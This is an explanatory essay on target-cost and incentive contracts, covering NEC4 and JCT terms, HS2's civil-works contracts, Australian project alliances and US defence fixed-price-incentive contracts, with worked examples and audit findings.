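The project manager can refuse some spending, known as Disallowed Cost. It includes costs that the supplier's records do not justify, costs that arose because the supplier failed to give an early warning, materials and people not used on the works, and the repair of defects after completion. If the project manager disallows £100, the client pays £100 less, but the recorded cost also falls by £100, so at an even split the supplier gets £50 back in the final share. The client therefore gains £50, and the supplier bears the whole £100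 instead of half.

The target changes through compensation events, which are changes to the work and other events whose risk the client carries. The parties price each event from the same cost categories and add the price to the target, or subtract it if the work shrinks. The supplier must give notice of most events within eight weeks or it may lose the increase in the target. An agreed price is not revised to match later costs, so each change acts as a small target of its own.

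Suppose the tender was £100 million and the parties agreed changes worth £8 million, so the target is now £108 million. If cost plus fee comes to £104 million, the supplier receives half of the £4 million saving. Without the adjustment to the target, it would owe half of a £4 million overrun. The client pays the share after completion and corrects it once the final costs are known.

### Where the JCT form differs

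The JCT form uses the same basic method, with Allowable Cost in place of Defined Cost. Jackson (2025), in *JCT Target Cost Contract, 2024 Edition*, and Pountney (2025), in *Target Cost contracts compared*, compare the two forms. The following differences most affect incentives.

| | NEC4 Option C | JCT Target Cost Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | A percentage of cost | A percentage of cost, or a fixed sum that moves with the target |
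| Repair of defects before completion | The client reimburses it as cost | The supplier pays |
| Payment of the share | After completion | With each interim payment, unless the parties choose otherwise |

The JCT form also defaults to a 50/50 split if the parties state no percentages. The fixed fee limits what the client pays, and Jackson doubts it has much other use, but it also removes the supplier's gain from spending more. By default the fee still rises in proportion to the target, which gives the supplier another reason to seek a higher target.

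Monthly sharing avoids a large bill at the end, but it depends on the client keeping the target up to date. Suppose the supplier spends £10 million in a month, including £2 million on a change the client has not yet assessed. The target for that month's work is still £8 million, so at an even split the client holds back £1 million, although nobody has overspent. A client that is slow to assess claims therefore keeps the supplier's money for longer. If the share is paid only at the end, the client finances the whole overrun until completion and then has to recover the supplier's part.

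### Share bands

The parties can also vary the share with the size of the saving or overrun. In Hide's example, the supplier takes 50% of any saving or overrun within 10% of the target, 25% of any further saving and 75% of any further overrun. The example below uses harsher bands to show the effect on incentives. The target is £100 million, and the parties share the first £10 million of any saving or overrun equally. The supplier gets 20% of any further saving and bears all of any further overrun. Figures are in millions of pounds, and cost includes the fee.

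| Final cost | Supplier's share | Client pays | Value to the supplier of £1 more on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +7 | 87 | 20p |
| 85 | +6 | 91 | 20p |
| 95 | +2.5 | 97.5 | 50p |
| 105 | −2.5 | 102.5 | 50p |
| 115 | −10 | 105 | £1 |
| 120 | −15 | 105 | £1 |

At a cost of 85, the supplier earns 5 on the first 10 of saving and 1 on the remaining 5. At 115, it loses 5 on the first 10 of overrun and all of the next 5. The client never pays more than 105, a cap that works like the price ceiling in US defence incentive contracts.

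The low share on large savings makes sense if the client suspects that a 15% saving comes from a padded target or thinner concrete, but it also weakens the reward for a clever redesign. Above 110 the contract becomes fixed-price, so the supplier has the strongest reason to skimp or dispute every change when it is already losing money.

### Earning the share without saving money

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of these contracts. Profit depends on the gap between target and cost, so the supplier gains as much from raising the target by a pound as from cutting the cost by a pound. At s = 0.5, each extra pound on the target adds 50p to the supplier's profit, whatever the supplier does afterwards.

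In the earlier model with k = £20 million, a supplier with an even split saves £10 million and earns £5 million for effort that it values at £2.5 million. If it persuades the client to accept a target £10 million too high, it earns another £5 million just by negotiating. The client then records a saving of £20 million, although only £10 million of it is real. Smith and Wood (2019) warn in their review of the British literature, *Target Cost Contracts and The Development of Collaborative Behaviours*, that an inflated target can reward ordinary or even poor work.

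Competition pushes the first target down. A supplier that needs the job may tender below its real estimate and plan to recover the difference through compensation events. Clients sometimes encourage this by beating the target down. King and Smith and Wood both argue that an unachievable target removes the incentive to save. But with a constant 50% share, a supplier that is £20 million over target still gains 50p from each pound it saves. An unachievable target can remove the incentive if the contract limits the supplier's loss and the overrun has passed that limit. It can also divert managers from running the site to writing claims, since a pound added to the target earns the supplier as much as a pound saved. This effect is harder to measure, but it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about divided attention.

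Claims are easier to make when the design is vague. Smith and Wood cite earlier work suggesting that target-cost contracts lead suppliers to propose frequent modifications to raise the target. If the parties agree a price for a change only after the supplier has done the work, they tend to use the actual cost. The target then rises by the same amount as the cost, so the supplier bears none of the overrun on that work. A contract with many such changes becomes cost-plus in practice, although the written share is still 50%.

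Smith and Wood report a warning that some suppliers may even spend more on purpose to earn the percentage fee. With a fee of 8%, this is profitable only if the supplier's share is below about 7.4%, because each extra pound spent earns a fee of 8p but the supplier bears its share of the full £1.08. An ordinary 50% share makes the extra spending unprofitable, but a limit on the supplier's losses can make it profitable again.

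The parties also dispute what counts as cost. An employee's annual bonus or a materials firm's yearly discount may cover several projects and has to be divided among them. King describes clients on large infrastructure projects who amended NEC3 to reimburse only costs "reasonably and properly" incurred, or to disallow any cost linked to a breach of contract. Such clauses let the client refuse to pay for waste, but the parties can disagree about whether the cost of inefficient work was "reasonably" incurred. Suppliers may also raise the target to cover the extra risk.

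The choice of allowable costs changes behaviour, for example over defects. King cites a study that put the median cost of rework at 4% of project cost, or 5% after allowing for under-reporting. On a £100 million contract with an even split and £5 million of rework before completion, the supplier would pay £2.5 million of that cost under NEC4 and all of it under the JCT form. Clients used to fixed prices find it hard to accept sharing the cost of rework under NEC4.

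The NEC rule does have an advantage, because a supplier that finds a defect before completion pays only half the cost of repairing it, but pays the full cost if the defect emerges later. If the repair costs the same either way, hiding the defect saves the supplier money on average only when the chance of discovery is below one half. Under the JCT form the supplier pays in full at both times, so hiding a defect saves money on average whenever there is some chance that nobody will find it. The JCT rule therefore gives the supplier more reason to avoid defects but less reason to reveal them. Which rule is better depends on how well the client inspects the work.

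### What practitioners report

Evidence on whether these contracts save money is thin. Smith and Wood name Heathrow's Terminal 5 and the 2012 Olympics as successes, but this does not show what they would have cost under another contract. The recorded saving can't show whether the contract saved money either, because it depends on the target the parties negotiated.

There are few interviews. Smith and Wood cite a 2005 study by Wood that interviewed 10 national contractors, one of whom described a contract under which the client kept all of the underspend. For his Delft master's thesis, *Collaboration through gain-and-pain-share mechanism*, Ooms (2021) examined five Dutch projects and interviewed their contract managers. He concluded that sharing gains and losses had helped cooperation. But he compared the projects on shared risk funds and bonuses, so his advice that target-cost contracts need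 a well-defined scope rests mostly on the literature and expert opinion. Both studies report the beliefs of people in the industry who had chosen or worked under the contracts they were judging.

Practitioners disagree about how complete the design must be. Several writers in Smith and Wood's review recommend target costs for work that is not yet fully defined, since the target can change with the design. Others expect value for money only when the target is well defined. Smith and Wood conclude that the design may be incomplete but should not need drastic changes later.

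Much of the literature Smith and Wood review advises against giving the supplier a share below 50%. Some of it overstates the case by claiming that a smaller share removes the incentive altogether. In the effort model, a share of 0.4 produces four-fifths of the saving that 0.5 does. Smith and Wood also report that Weitzman favours a larger share when the supplier has great scope to cut costs, whereas Broome (2002) favours a larger share when the scope is small, to keep the supplier interested. The formula k/(k + rσ²) supports Weitzman. Broome's view makes sense if a supplier ignores rewards below some minimum size, which the formula does not allow for. An older study of defence contracts that Smith and Wood cite concluded that clients gain more from estimating the target accurately than from elaborate sharing rules.

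### HS2's civil-works contracts

High Speed Two (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The client is HS2 Ltd, a government-owned company. The suppliers for the main civil engineering, including the tunnels, viaducts and embankments, are four joint ventures of construction firms. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *High Speed 2 Line* describes their contracts as two-stage design-and-build, following the NEC3 Option C model.

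The government has not published the share percentages or any limits on them. The transport department commissioned the independent *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (Stewart, 2025), but the published version leaves out the chapter on these contracts for commercial reasons. Elsewhere in the review, Stewart reports that more of the joint ventures' incentive payment depended on schedule than on cost, that rising costs removed the cost incentive "relatively early on", and that the joint ventures "get more money as more is spent".

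A target-cost contract behaves this way when it limits the supplier's loss. Suppose the target is £100 million, overruns are split evenly, the fee is 8% and the supplier's loss is limited to £5 million. Once cost plus fee passes £110 million, the supplier's loss has reached its limit, and each further pound of cost earns it 8p. HS2's figures may differ, but Stewart's description implies that the supplier's effective share of extra cost fell to zero or below for much of the work.

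The targets made this outcome likely. According to Stewart, the baseline costs in the contracts reflected what seemed affordable, while HS2 Ltd kept the risk of a long list of exclusions and assumptions. Both the expected productivity gains and the allowance for those risks proved very optimistic. On the Thames Tideway sewer tunnel, by contrast, the board and executives spent three days reviewing the cost estimate before it became the baseline for the contracts.

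The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *High Speed Two reset* (2026) that HS2 Ltd's cost forecast for the main civil works rose by £6 billion in 2019 prices between 2020 and September 2023. Prior's *HS2 renegotiates contracts with construction giants* (2026) reports that by 2024 the joint ventures had used up the original £15 billion budget with the work far from finished.

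The emphasis on schedule also failed to keep the work on time for long. Construction Enquirer's *HS2 to spend £100m shutting sites where work never started* (2024) quotes the National Audit Office still describing the works as on schedule in July 2024. Morby's *Mark Wild radical reset plan to rescue HS2* (2025) reports that eight months later HS2 Ltd's chief executive, Mark Wild, wrote that suppliers had completed a third of the civil works against a planned 75%. The two statements may measure progress against different programmes, but the joint ventures clearly missed the original one.

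HS2 Ltd also fell behind in checking the bills. In March 2025 it had close to £5 billion of civil and station costs to verify, and the delay averaged 21 months, ranging from six months to five years on individual contracts. After a series of audits, HS2 Ltd and its suppliers had identified about £500 million of disallowable costs by May 2026, which were outside the contract or lacked records. A client that pays nearly all the extra cost depends on this checking, and after such a delay it is much harder to find out why a crew was on site on a given day.

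HS2 Ltd tried to renegotiate the contracts in spring 2024 to move risk to the joint ventures, but the talks failed. The National Audit Office explains that HS2 Ltd did not know its costs to date well enough, had no reliable estimate of the total, and had made a proposal the joint ventures found unattractive. From April 2025 HS2 Ltd instead settled past costs first, then offered to pay more for work that finishes early and efficiently. It missed its own deadline of spring 2026, but by the end of July it had signed new contracts with two of the joint ventures, EKFB and Align, which together cover more than 100 km of the route.

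### How much the sharing rule explains

HS2's old contracts explain only part of its rising cost. HS2 Ltd now says they placed almost all the risk on the taxpayer because they failed to encourage suppliers to meet cost or schedule targets. The whole programme should now cost between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion. Excluding inflation, the National Audit Office puts the increase since 2020 at £36–37 billion in 2019 prices and attributes it mainly to changes of scope, underestimation and inefficient delivery. The government's *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026) links a third of the overall increase to inflation and the rest to missing work, underestimation and inefficient delivery.

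Of these causes, the sharing rule mainly affects delivery. A supplier with a strong share might have used fewer crews or cheaper methods, but it couldn't have avoided work that was missing from the original plan. Stewart gives examples of costs that no share would have prevented. The contracts assumed that planning and environmental approvals would take 56 days, but some took more than a year. HS2 Ltd estimated £245 million for changes arising from petitions to Parliament, but they cost closer to £1.2 billion.

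HS2 Ltd hopes that the commercial reset, which includes the new contracts, will save around £2 billion, partly by avoiding the cost of longer work. That is less than 6% of the cost increase, though the comparison is rough because the saving applies only to the remaining work, uses a different price base and is still an aim. Better terms in 2020 might have saved more, but a saving of this size would explain only a small part of the doubling in cost.

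Stewart reports that the client signed both stages of the civil contracts before the design was mature enough, partly to keep up momentum and partly for fear of cancellation. An immature design probably makes the target cost too low, so the supplier reaches any limit on its loss sooner. It also leads to more changes, each of which reopens the target. An immature design can therefore remove the sharing rule's incentive, even if the contract's terms would have worked on a well-defined job.

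A higher share would not have been an easy fix either. In the earlier effort-and-risk example, an unfinished design that doubled the standard deviation of the cost would cut the best share from 0.67 to 0.33. Suppliers facing that uncertainty would have asked for a much larger fee or refused to sign, as the joint ventures did when HS2 Ltd tried to pass risk to them in 2024. A weak cost incentive may have been reasonable at that stage of design. The mistakes were to start building so early and to run something close to a cost-plus contract without enough people to check the costs. Stewart criticises HS2 Ltd's "lean" client model for the second mistake. The government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026) lists the immature design alongside contract terms that did not manage risk.

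HS2 offers no clean test of these causes. The forecast costs of Old Oak Common and Curzon Street stations more than doubled, which the National Audit Office blames on immature design, underestimated complexity, site constraints and replanning. But HS2 Ltd reimburses costs on the station contracts too, so they do not show what would have happened under a different payment rule.

The same problem appeared one level up, between the transport department and HS2 Ltd. In 2020 the department set HS2 Ltd a target of £40 billion in 2019 prices. By the department's own method, HS2 Ltd had only an even chance of meeting it. By autumn 2022 HS2 Ltd had told the department that it could not stay within the target. Stewart observes that people start to ignore performance measures when a target becomes unrealistic, and recommends setting such targets so that there is a 70% chance of meeting them.

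The new civil contracts carry a similar risk, because HS2 Ltd is negotiating them before it has a firm estimate. The National Audit Office describes the May 2026 cost figures as highly uncertain, and HS2 Ltd does not expect a final baseline until spring 2027, several months after it plans to finish the negotiations.

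## Project alliances, where all parties share the result

Under their contracts, HS2 Ltd and its joint ventures shared costs, but they still negotiated targets and bills as opposing parties. In a project alliance, the client, designers and builders sign one agreement and run the project through a joint team. They all gain or lose according to the result of the whole project, whoever caused it.

### From oil platforms to public works

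BP pioneered alliances in the early 1990s on North Sea oil and gas projects such as the Andrew field. The oil companies wanted to divide risk more fairly on complex projects and have less combative relations with their suppliers, according to *Alliancing* (Morwood, Scott and Pitcher, 2008), a guide by staff of the engineering consultancy AECOM.

Australia's first alliances followed in 1994. One built the Wandoo B platform for the oil company Ampolex, on a high-risk field off Western Australia. Morwood and colleagues put the project's value at A$364 million and report that it cost A$13 million less than the approved budget, a saving of about 3.5%. The platform also began production at least seven months sooner than the best comparable platforms. These figures come from a report by the Australian Constructors Association, a contractors' trade body, and the saving depends on how generous the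 budget was.

The method reached the public sector in 1997 with Sydney's Northside Storage Tunnel, which had to be ready to keep sewage out of the harbour during the 2000 Olympics. Sydney Water chose its partners by interview, judging their competence and commitment, and agreed the target cost with them afterwards. The tunnel was ready in time and cost 3.3% more than the original target, after an adjustment for inflation and accounting changes.

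Other public clients copied the approach. *In Pursuit of Additional Value* (Department of Treasury and Finance, Victoria, 2009) puts the value of road, rail and water alliances in four states between 2004 and 2009 at A$32 billion, or 29% of all Australian spending in those sectors.

### The three-part payment

The client reimburses the suppliers' direct costs, including site overheads, and the suppliers open their accounts to the client's auditors. The client also pays a fee for head-office overheads and normal profit. Finally, the suppliers take a share of the pain or gain, which depends on the cost of the whole project and usually on other results such as safety. In the most common version that the Victorian study found, the suppliers keep half of any saving without limit and bear half of any overrun until they have lost their whole fee.

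Beyond their direct costs, the suppliers therefore receive

**fee + s × (target cost − actual cost) + quality payment**

with a minimum of zero. The first two terms are the ordinary profit formula. In an alliance, though, the actual cost covers everyone's work, and the suppliers divide their share among themselves in agreed proportions.

Pooling gives each firm a reason to help the others. Suppose the suppliers take half of any saving and the designer gets 20% of that half. If A$1 million of extra design work cuts construction costs by A$5 million, the project saves A$4 million and the designer earns A$0.4 million. Under a separate fixed-price contract, the designer would have paid for the extra work and earned nothing from the cheaper construction.

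But pooling weakens each firm's incentive to control its own costs. The designer loses only 10 cents for each dollar it wastes. A builder with the other 80% of the firms' share loses 40 cents, compared with 50 cents if it shared costs with the client alone. Under the earlier effort model, each firm acting alone would therefore save less. An alliance relies on joint management to make up the difference.

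### Scoring quality alongside cost

Alliances also score performance in "key result areas", such as safety, environmental care and community relations. According to Morwood and colleagues, the client sets a minimum standard, usually at or slightly above ordinary industry performance, and suppliers that only just meet it neither gain nor lose.

The numbers below are illustrative. The target is A$200 million, the fixed fee is an additional A$16 million, and the parties split savings and overruns evenly. The quality score runs from −100 to +100, with zero as the minimum standard, and each point is worth A$40,000. Figures are in millions of Australian dollars.

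| Result | Direct cost | Cost share | Quality payment | Suppliers receive beyond cost | Client pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On target, score 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 216 |
| Saving of 10, score 0 | 190 | +5 | 0 | 21 | 211 |
| Saving of 10, score −60 | 190 | +5 | −2.4 | 18.6 | 208.6 |
| Overrun of 40, score 0 | 240 | −16 (limit) | 0 | 0 | 240 |

With a score of −60, the suppliers lose almost half of what they earned by saving money. They still finish A$2.6 million better off than if they had met the target with an acceptable score.

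Whether the score deters a shortcut depends on how much the shortcut saves. Suppose A$3 million of the saving came from cheap road surfacing and too few safety staff, and that this shortcut caused the whole fall in the score. The suppliers gained A$1.5 million from it through the cost share but lost A$2.4 million through the score, so it left them worse off. They would have profited if it had lowered the score by fewer than 37.5 points. If the assessors never notice a shortcut, the suppliers keep their full share of the saving, as with the unmeasured tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

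A stricter client could refuse to share any saving unless the score reached the minimum. The suppliers in the example would then lose the whole A$5 million gain. Suppliers who missed the minimum by a single point would lose it too, which would put heavy pressure on the scorers.

A quality score can also lead the client to pay for quality it doesn't need. The Victorian study describes a hypothetical road contract that limits peak-hour delays during construction to 15 minutes, and an alliance that finds a way to cut them to two. The result looks outstanding, but it is worthwhile only if the government values the shorter delay more than the cost of achieving it. The study found that targets often included the cost of pursuing outstanding results. The client then pays for the extra work through a higher target and may also pay a bonus if the work succeeds.

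### The limit on losses

In the example, the suppliers' fee runs out when the overrun reaches A$32 million. Their effective share of any further overrun is zero, as seems to have happened on HS2. By then they have already lost money on the job, because the fee was meant to cover their head-office costs.

The Victorian study criticises this limit because a project is most likely to reach it when it is already in trouble and the client most needs the suppliers' help. Without the limit, though, suppliers would want a larger fee. The study objects mainly to clients prescribing the same limit for everyone, regardless of the project's risks and how much risk the suppliers are willing to take.

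### Unanimous decisions and the no-blame clause

A leadership team of senior people from every party governs the alliance, and its decisions must be unanimous. The client can therefore order a change on its own only where the agreement reserves that power to it, and the suppliers can't outvote the client. A separate management team runs the daily work.

The parties also agree not to sue one another. *Performance of Project Alliancing in Australasia* (Walker, Harley and Mills, 2015) gives illegality and gross negligence as the exceptions. Under this no-blame clause, a designer who finds an error in its drawings can report it without facing a claim, and the cost of correcting it goes into the shared total. Every party then has a reason to find the cheapest repair instead of proving who was at fault.

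In return, the client gives up the right to recover the cost of a supplier's mistakes. Professional indemnity insurance may not pay either, because it normally covers only cases where somebody is liable, and the parties have agreed that nobody is. Alliances often buy special cover for the project instead. The Victorian study estimates that insurance of all kinds costs 1–2% of the target.

Many agreements also left out the requirement, used in ordinary target-cost contracts to protect the client, that costs be reasonable and properly incurred. The auditor therefore checked only that the suppliers had spent the money, and the client had to rely on its own people on the joint team to spot waste. This is presumably one reason why the alliance managers interviewed for *Longitudinal Study of Performance in Large Australasian Public Sector Infrastructure Alliances 2008-2013* (Walker, Harley and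 Mills, 2013) consistently said that the client's representative must be closely involved.

### What Australian projects cost

Four state treasuries commissioned the Victorian study to find out whether alliances gave value for money. Researchers from the consultancy Evans & Peck and the University of Melbourne surveyed members of 46 public alliances, each worth more than A$100 million, and examined 14 of these in detail using interviews and project documents. Of the 14, six were water projects, five were roads and three were railways, and nine were in Queensland. Only two clients had chosen their suppliers partly on price. Some Evans & Peck staff had worked on or advised some of the alliances, and the firm used internal reviews to guard against bias.

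The final cost was on average 45–55% above the estimate in the business case, the document on which the government had approved the project. Most of this increase came before the parties agreed the first target, which was already 35–45% above the estimate. Later adjustments, almost certainly for extra work, raised the target by another 5–10%. The final cost was about 0.5% below the adjusted target. A project estimated at A$100 million would thus have had a first target of about A$140 million, an adjusted target of about A$150 million and a final cost just over A$149 million. The suppliers' half of the saving would have been less than A$0.4 million.

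About four-fifths of the growth therefore happened before the pain-gain share could have any effect. *STOP PRESS* (Jones, 2009), a short summary for the industry, gives only the total growth, without this breakdown, beside the study's figures for other methods. Those were about 20% for traditional contracts and 5–10% for public-private partnerships, where a private consortium also finances the project.

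That comparison doesn't show that an alliance makes the same project more expensive. Clients often choose alliances for urgent work whose scope is still unclear, and early estimates for such work are likely to be too low under any contract. The researchers acknowledged this but also found that business cases often lacked a robust budget. An alliance could start work without one, whereas a fixed-price tender would have exposed the problem sooner.

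The alliances did better on disputes and timing. No dispute in the 14 alliances had to be settled outside the alliance, although the no-blame clause rules out most lawsuits. Construction started many months earlier than traditional contracts would have allowed, and most projects met the completion date in the business case. The researchers expected clients to pay a significant premium for starting early, but did not measure it.

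The clients' representatives, who worked in the alliances they were rating, rated quality, safety, environmental care and community relations above expectations or better. Both they and the suppliers believed that their alliances had achieved outstanding results. The researchers found little sign of this, but they used a demanding definition of outstanding, which required something that nobody had done before.

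Walker and colleagues later combined telephone surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012 covering 61 completed alliances, two of them in New Zealand. The final cost averaged 4.07% below the last approved target, ranging from 34% below to 31% above. Of the 60 projects they charted, 34 finished below target, 17 finished on target, and only four exceeded it by more than 5%.

This is a good record against the target, but the survey compared costs with the last approved target, not the business case, so it misses the stage at which the 14 Victorian cases had most of their cost growth. In the five alliances that finished more than 15% below target, the managers gave changes of scope as the main reason, so some of the apparent saving may have come from doing less work. The sample came largely from the alliance industry's own association, and one manager answered for each project. Walker and colleagues call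 the results indicative.

### The dispute over soft targets

Supporters credit good results to joint management and trust. Lahdenperä (2017) argues in *Towards a Coherent Theory of Project Alliancing* that on uncertain projects, suppliers under traditional contracts add large allowances for risk and protect their own interests. An alliance brings their expertise together early, while the design can still change, and gives them a common interest in the whole project. Walker and colleagues add that a joint team can examine risks that a traditional budget would cover with a contingency sum.

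Lahdenperä's own evidence comes from a road tunnel in Tampere, Finland. He interviewed all eight members of its leadership team twice and mapped what each thought would lead to good value. He concluded that the features of an alliance strengthen one another. But the eight were running the alliance, and the second interviews took place when the team was ready to start building, so the maps mostly show what they expected.

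Critics worry that suppliers will push for an inflated target, since they gain from a higher one, as in a two-party contract. An alliance makes this harder for the client to resist, because the suppliers help to prepare the estimate as members of a team that has promised to act in good faith. Their staff often have more commercial experience than the client's. If the client chose them without asking for a price, it has no rival offer to compare with the estimate.

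Construction often began before the parties had agreed the target, which further weakened the client's position. The client could still end the agreement, but it would lose the time it had chosen an alliance to save. In 2006, the anti-corruption commission in New South Wales warned that a partner chosen before the price was settled might raise the agreed cost or over-design the project.

The strongest hint in the Victorian study that targets were soft is how closely final costs matched them. The 14 alliances finished within about 2% of their adjusted targets, whereas ordinary estimates can miss by 10–20%. The researchers called this statistically improbable. They thought it most likely that teams had adjusted targets towards the costs they already expected, that early savings had disappeared later, or that teams had spent savings on extra work because a large saving would make the target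 look too generous. Suppliers entitled to half of any saving would have little reason to spend it unless they cared more about winning the next alliance.

Results in the later survey spread much more widely, so the match looks less typical, although 17 of 60 projects finishing on target is still a high number. Neither study can prove that targets were soft, because that would require an independent estimate of what each job should have cost. Walker and colleagues saw no evidence of generous budgets because the teams had prepared them in the usual way, but the critics object to that method.

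Lahdenperä considers the Victorian criticism out of line with most research and says it does not make clear how difficult the individual projects were. He also concedes that one-off projects are very hard to compare conclusively. However, much of the favourable research is qualitative and relies on participants' views.

### Pricing in competition and checking the estimate

A client can restore competition by paying two teams to develop a design and a target, then choosing between them on price as well as quality. In the two alliances that did this, the researchers estimated that the target was 5–10% lower than it would have been without price competition. They based this estimate on differences in site overheads, design costs, suppliers' profit margins and the cost of preparing the target. Preparing the target also cost less, by about 2% of the target's value, even though the client paid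 two teams. The researchers attributed this to clearer project definition, a fixed timetable and the option of limiting what each team could claim.

Two cases can't establish the size of the effect, because the competitive projects may also have been easier to define. But they are evidence against some objections to competition. Clients reported equally good working relationships in both groups, and the researchers saw no sign that competing teams had underpriced risk and argued about it later. The two groups finished equally close to their targets, which suggests that the lower targets led to lower final costs.

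Competition took much more of the clients' management time. Suppliers also strongly preferred selection without a price, and many told clients they did not intend to take part otherwise. Clients were competing for suppliers during a construction boom, so they had little power to insist. The researchers nevertheless recommended price competition as the default. They judged, without measuring it, that all their recommendations together, including better business cases, could cut final costs by 5–15%.

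Most alliances relied on an independent estimator to check the target instead. The estimator often worked for the whole alliance on a small budget, and some checked only the unit prices. An estimator who only confirms that concrete costs A$300 a cubic metre won't notice that the design uses too much of it. The alliance could also go ahead without resolving the estimator's objections if it was under pressure to start. The researchers recommended that the estimator report to the client alone, review the design and construction method, and prepare a separate estimate. They did not measure how much any estimator lowered a target.

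Clients can also ask suppliers to compete on part of the price, such as profit margins and overheads, and compare the rest with earlier projects. The researchers advised the client to pick those projects itself, since suppliers would otherwise choose ones that favour them. Hard bargaining may also help. In a few of the alliances, negotiation cut the target substantially without harming the project's objectives or the suppliers' margins, so those first targets probably contained some slack.

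## US defence incentive contracts with a price ceiling

Unlike a project alliance, which limits the suppliers' losses, the usual American defence incentive contract limits the client's payment, so the supplier pays any costs beyond the limit.

### How the ceiling works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) calls this a fixed-price-incentive contract. Under FAR's *Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts*, the parties negotiate a target cost, a target profit, a formula for adjusting the profit, and a price ceiling at the outset. The ceiling is the most the government will pay, unless another clause adjusts it. The profit has no upper or lower limit. American buyers write the split with the government's share first, so 70/30 means the supplier's share s is 0.3.

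Suppose the target cost is $100 million, the target profit $10 million and the price ceiling $120 million, with a 70/30 split. If the work costs $100 million, the government pays $110 million. Each extra dollar of cost raises that price by 70 cents and lowers the supplier's profit by 30 cents. The price can rise by only $10 million, and 10 ÷ 0.7 is 14.3, so it reaches the ceiling when the work has cost $114.3 million. Contract specialists call this the point of total assumption, because the supplier pays all further costs.

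**point of total assumption = target cost + (ceiling − target cost − target profit) / client's share of overruns**

The supplier's profit at that point is 5.7 (120 minus 114.3). Each further dollar of cost reduces that profit by a dollar, until it reaches zero at a cost of 120.

A cost-plus-incentive-fee contract uses the same kind of formula but has a minimum fee instead of a price ceiling. Once the supplier's fee falls to the minimum, the government reimburses all further allowable costs. The table compares the two contracts, assuming a minimum fee of 4.

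| Final cost | Price ceiling: supplier's profit | Price ceiling: client pays | Minimum fee: supplier's fee | Minimum fee: client pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13 | 103 | 13 | 103 |
| 110 | 7 | 117 | 7 | 117 |
| 114.3 | 5.7 | 120 | 5.7 | 120 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 | 4 | 124 |
| 130 | −10 | 120 | 4 | 134 |

The two contracts are identical up to a cost of 114.3. In a large overrun, the supplier's share becomes 1 under the first and 0 under the second.

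When the government takes a larger share of cost overruns, the price reaches the ceiling at a lower cost, which brings the point of total assumption closer. In this example, the point would be 112.5 with an 80/20 split. With a 50/50 split it would be 120, where the profit is already zero.

Once the price reaches the ceiling, the contract works like a fixed price, and the supplier is again tempted to cut corners. In the earlier model with shortcuts, raising the supplier's share s from 0.3 to 1 more than triples both honest savings and shortcuts. The client also stops sharing in the savings. If the supplier expects to finish at a cost of $105 million and skips a $1 million inspection, the client pays $700,000 less. If the supplier expects to finish at $125 million, the client pays $120 million with or without the inspection.

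The supplier's incentives depend on its expected final cost, not its spending so far. A supplier that has spent 60 but expects to finish at 125 already keeps every dollar it saves. It also gains a full dollar from each dollar that a contract change adds to the ceiling, but nothing from a higher target with the same ceiling.

### Whether sharing lowers the cost or moves the target

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 573 fixed-price-incentive contracts at six defence purchasing offices for *Incentive Contracts* (1987). Only 62 had a final price. Of these, 33 finished above the target price, 27 below and two exactly on it, and no office's total final price exceeded its total target price by more than 1.76%. GAO found no relationship between the cost-sharing split and whether a contract met its target.

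This result doesn't show that the split has no effect on costs, because the parties negotiate the target knowing what the split will be. Suppose two identical jobs would each cost 100 with ordinary effort. The first supplier has a 50% share and saves 8, but the client expected this and negotiated a target of 92, so there is no underrun. The second has a 10% share and saves only 1, but it negotiated a target of 104, so its final cost of 99 is recorded as an underrun of 5.

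Even if larger shares had gone with larger underruns, this would not have shown that larger shares lead suppliers to save more, since a supplier with a larger share also has more reason to bargain for a high target cost. As with the Australian alliances, GAO had no independent estimates that could separate real savings from the effects of bargaining. The 62 contracts that had reached a final price may also differ from the 511 that had not.

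The type of contract can affect the target cost, as one negotiation shows. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017), the Navy asked for a fixed-price-incentive contract for the amphibious ship LPD 21. The shipbuilder replied that this would force it to propose an "excessively conservative and unaffordable" target cost. The Navy had no other bidder and agreed to a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract. The shipbuilder had an interest in making this claim, but the claim fits the trade-off between effort and risk.

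The Pentagon's director of defence pricing made the same argument for sharing when he told GAO that contractors price every risk into a fixed-price offer. Under an incentive contract, the government gets part of that money back if the risks don't materialise. He believed that wider use of these contracts, together with a more cost-conscious workforce, had saved billions of dollars. But a later GAO review found that the defence department had not assessed how much the contracts contributed to its cost and schedule results. By fiscal year 2019, incentive contracts made up almost half of the $65 billion the department committed to its major programmes that year, according to GAO.

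### What GAO found on Navy ships

Between November 2005 and November 2015, 19 of the Navy's 23 contracts for building new ships were fixed-price-incentive contracts. GAO examined six of them in detail, covering 40 ships, but did not choose them as a representative sample.

Most of the six split overruns evenly, but the ceilings were high. Defence guidance suggests starting from a ceiling of 120% of the target cost, and the Navy accepted a higher one for 38 of the 40 ships. The Navy had little bargaining power, because most of the big yards have no other major customer and it wants them to survive, so it may keep buying from a yard that performs badly. Commercial ship buyers can choose among yards around the world. GAO found that they use only firm fixed prices, with penalties for delay, and usually get their ships on time and at the agreed cost.

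By December 2015 the yards had delivered 11 ships under the six contracts, eight of them above the target cost.

| Ships delivered | Final cost against target | Position when the Navy agreed the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Three transfer and mobile base ships | 4% to 13% below | The builder used a commercial ship design |
| Two Virginia-class submarines | About 2% above | The builder had already delivered five |
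| Two Littoral Combat Ships | At least 15% above | Each yard had delivered one, far above the contract value |
| Four San Antonio-class amphibious ships | 27% to 45% above | The first ship had cost $800 million more than planned |

The ships with the best-understood costs came closest to their targets or beat them. The FAR allows these contracts only when the buyer has enough information to set a reasonable target, and the contracts in the last two rows hardly met that condition. Hurricane Katrina also damaged the San Antonio yard just before the Navy agreed the contract, and later design changes added labour. Six contracts are too few to show how much of the difference in cost came from the split.

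Three of the four San Antonio ships finished above their price ceilings, and all four were 15 to 20 months behind their original schedules. The builder lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Having to pay every dollar above the ceiling did not prevent the builder's overrun, but it may have limited it. Across the delivered ships, the Navy paid over $549 million of the cost growth and the builders about $430 million.

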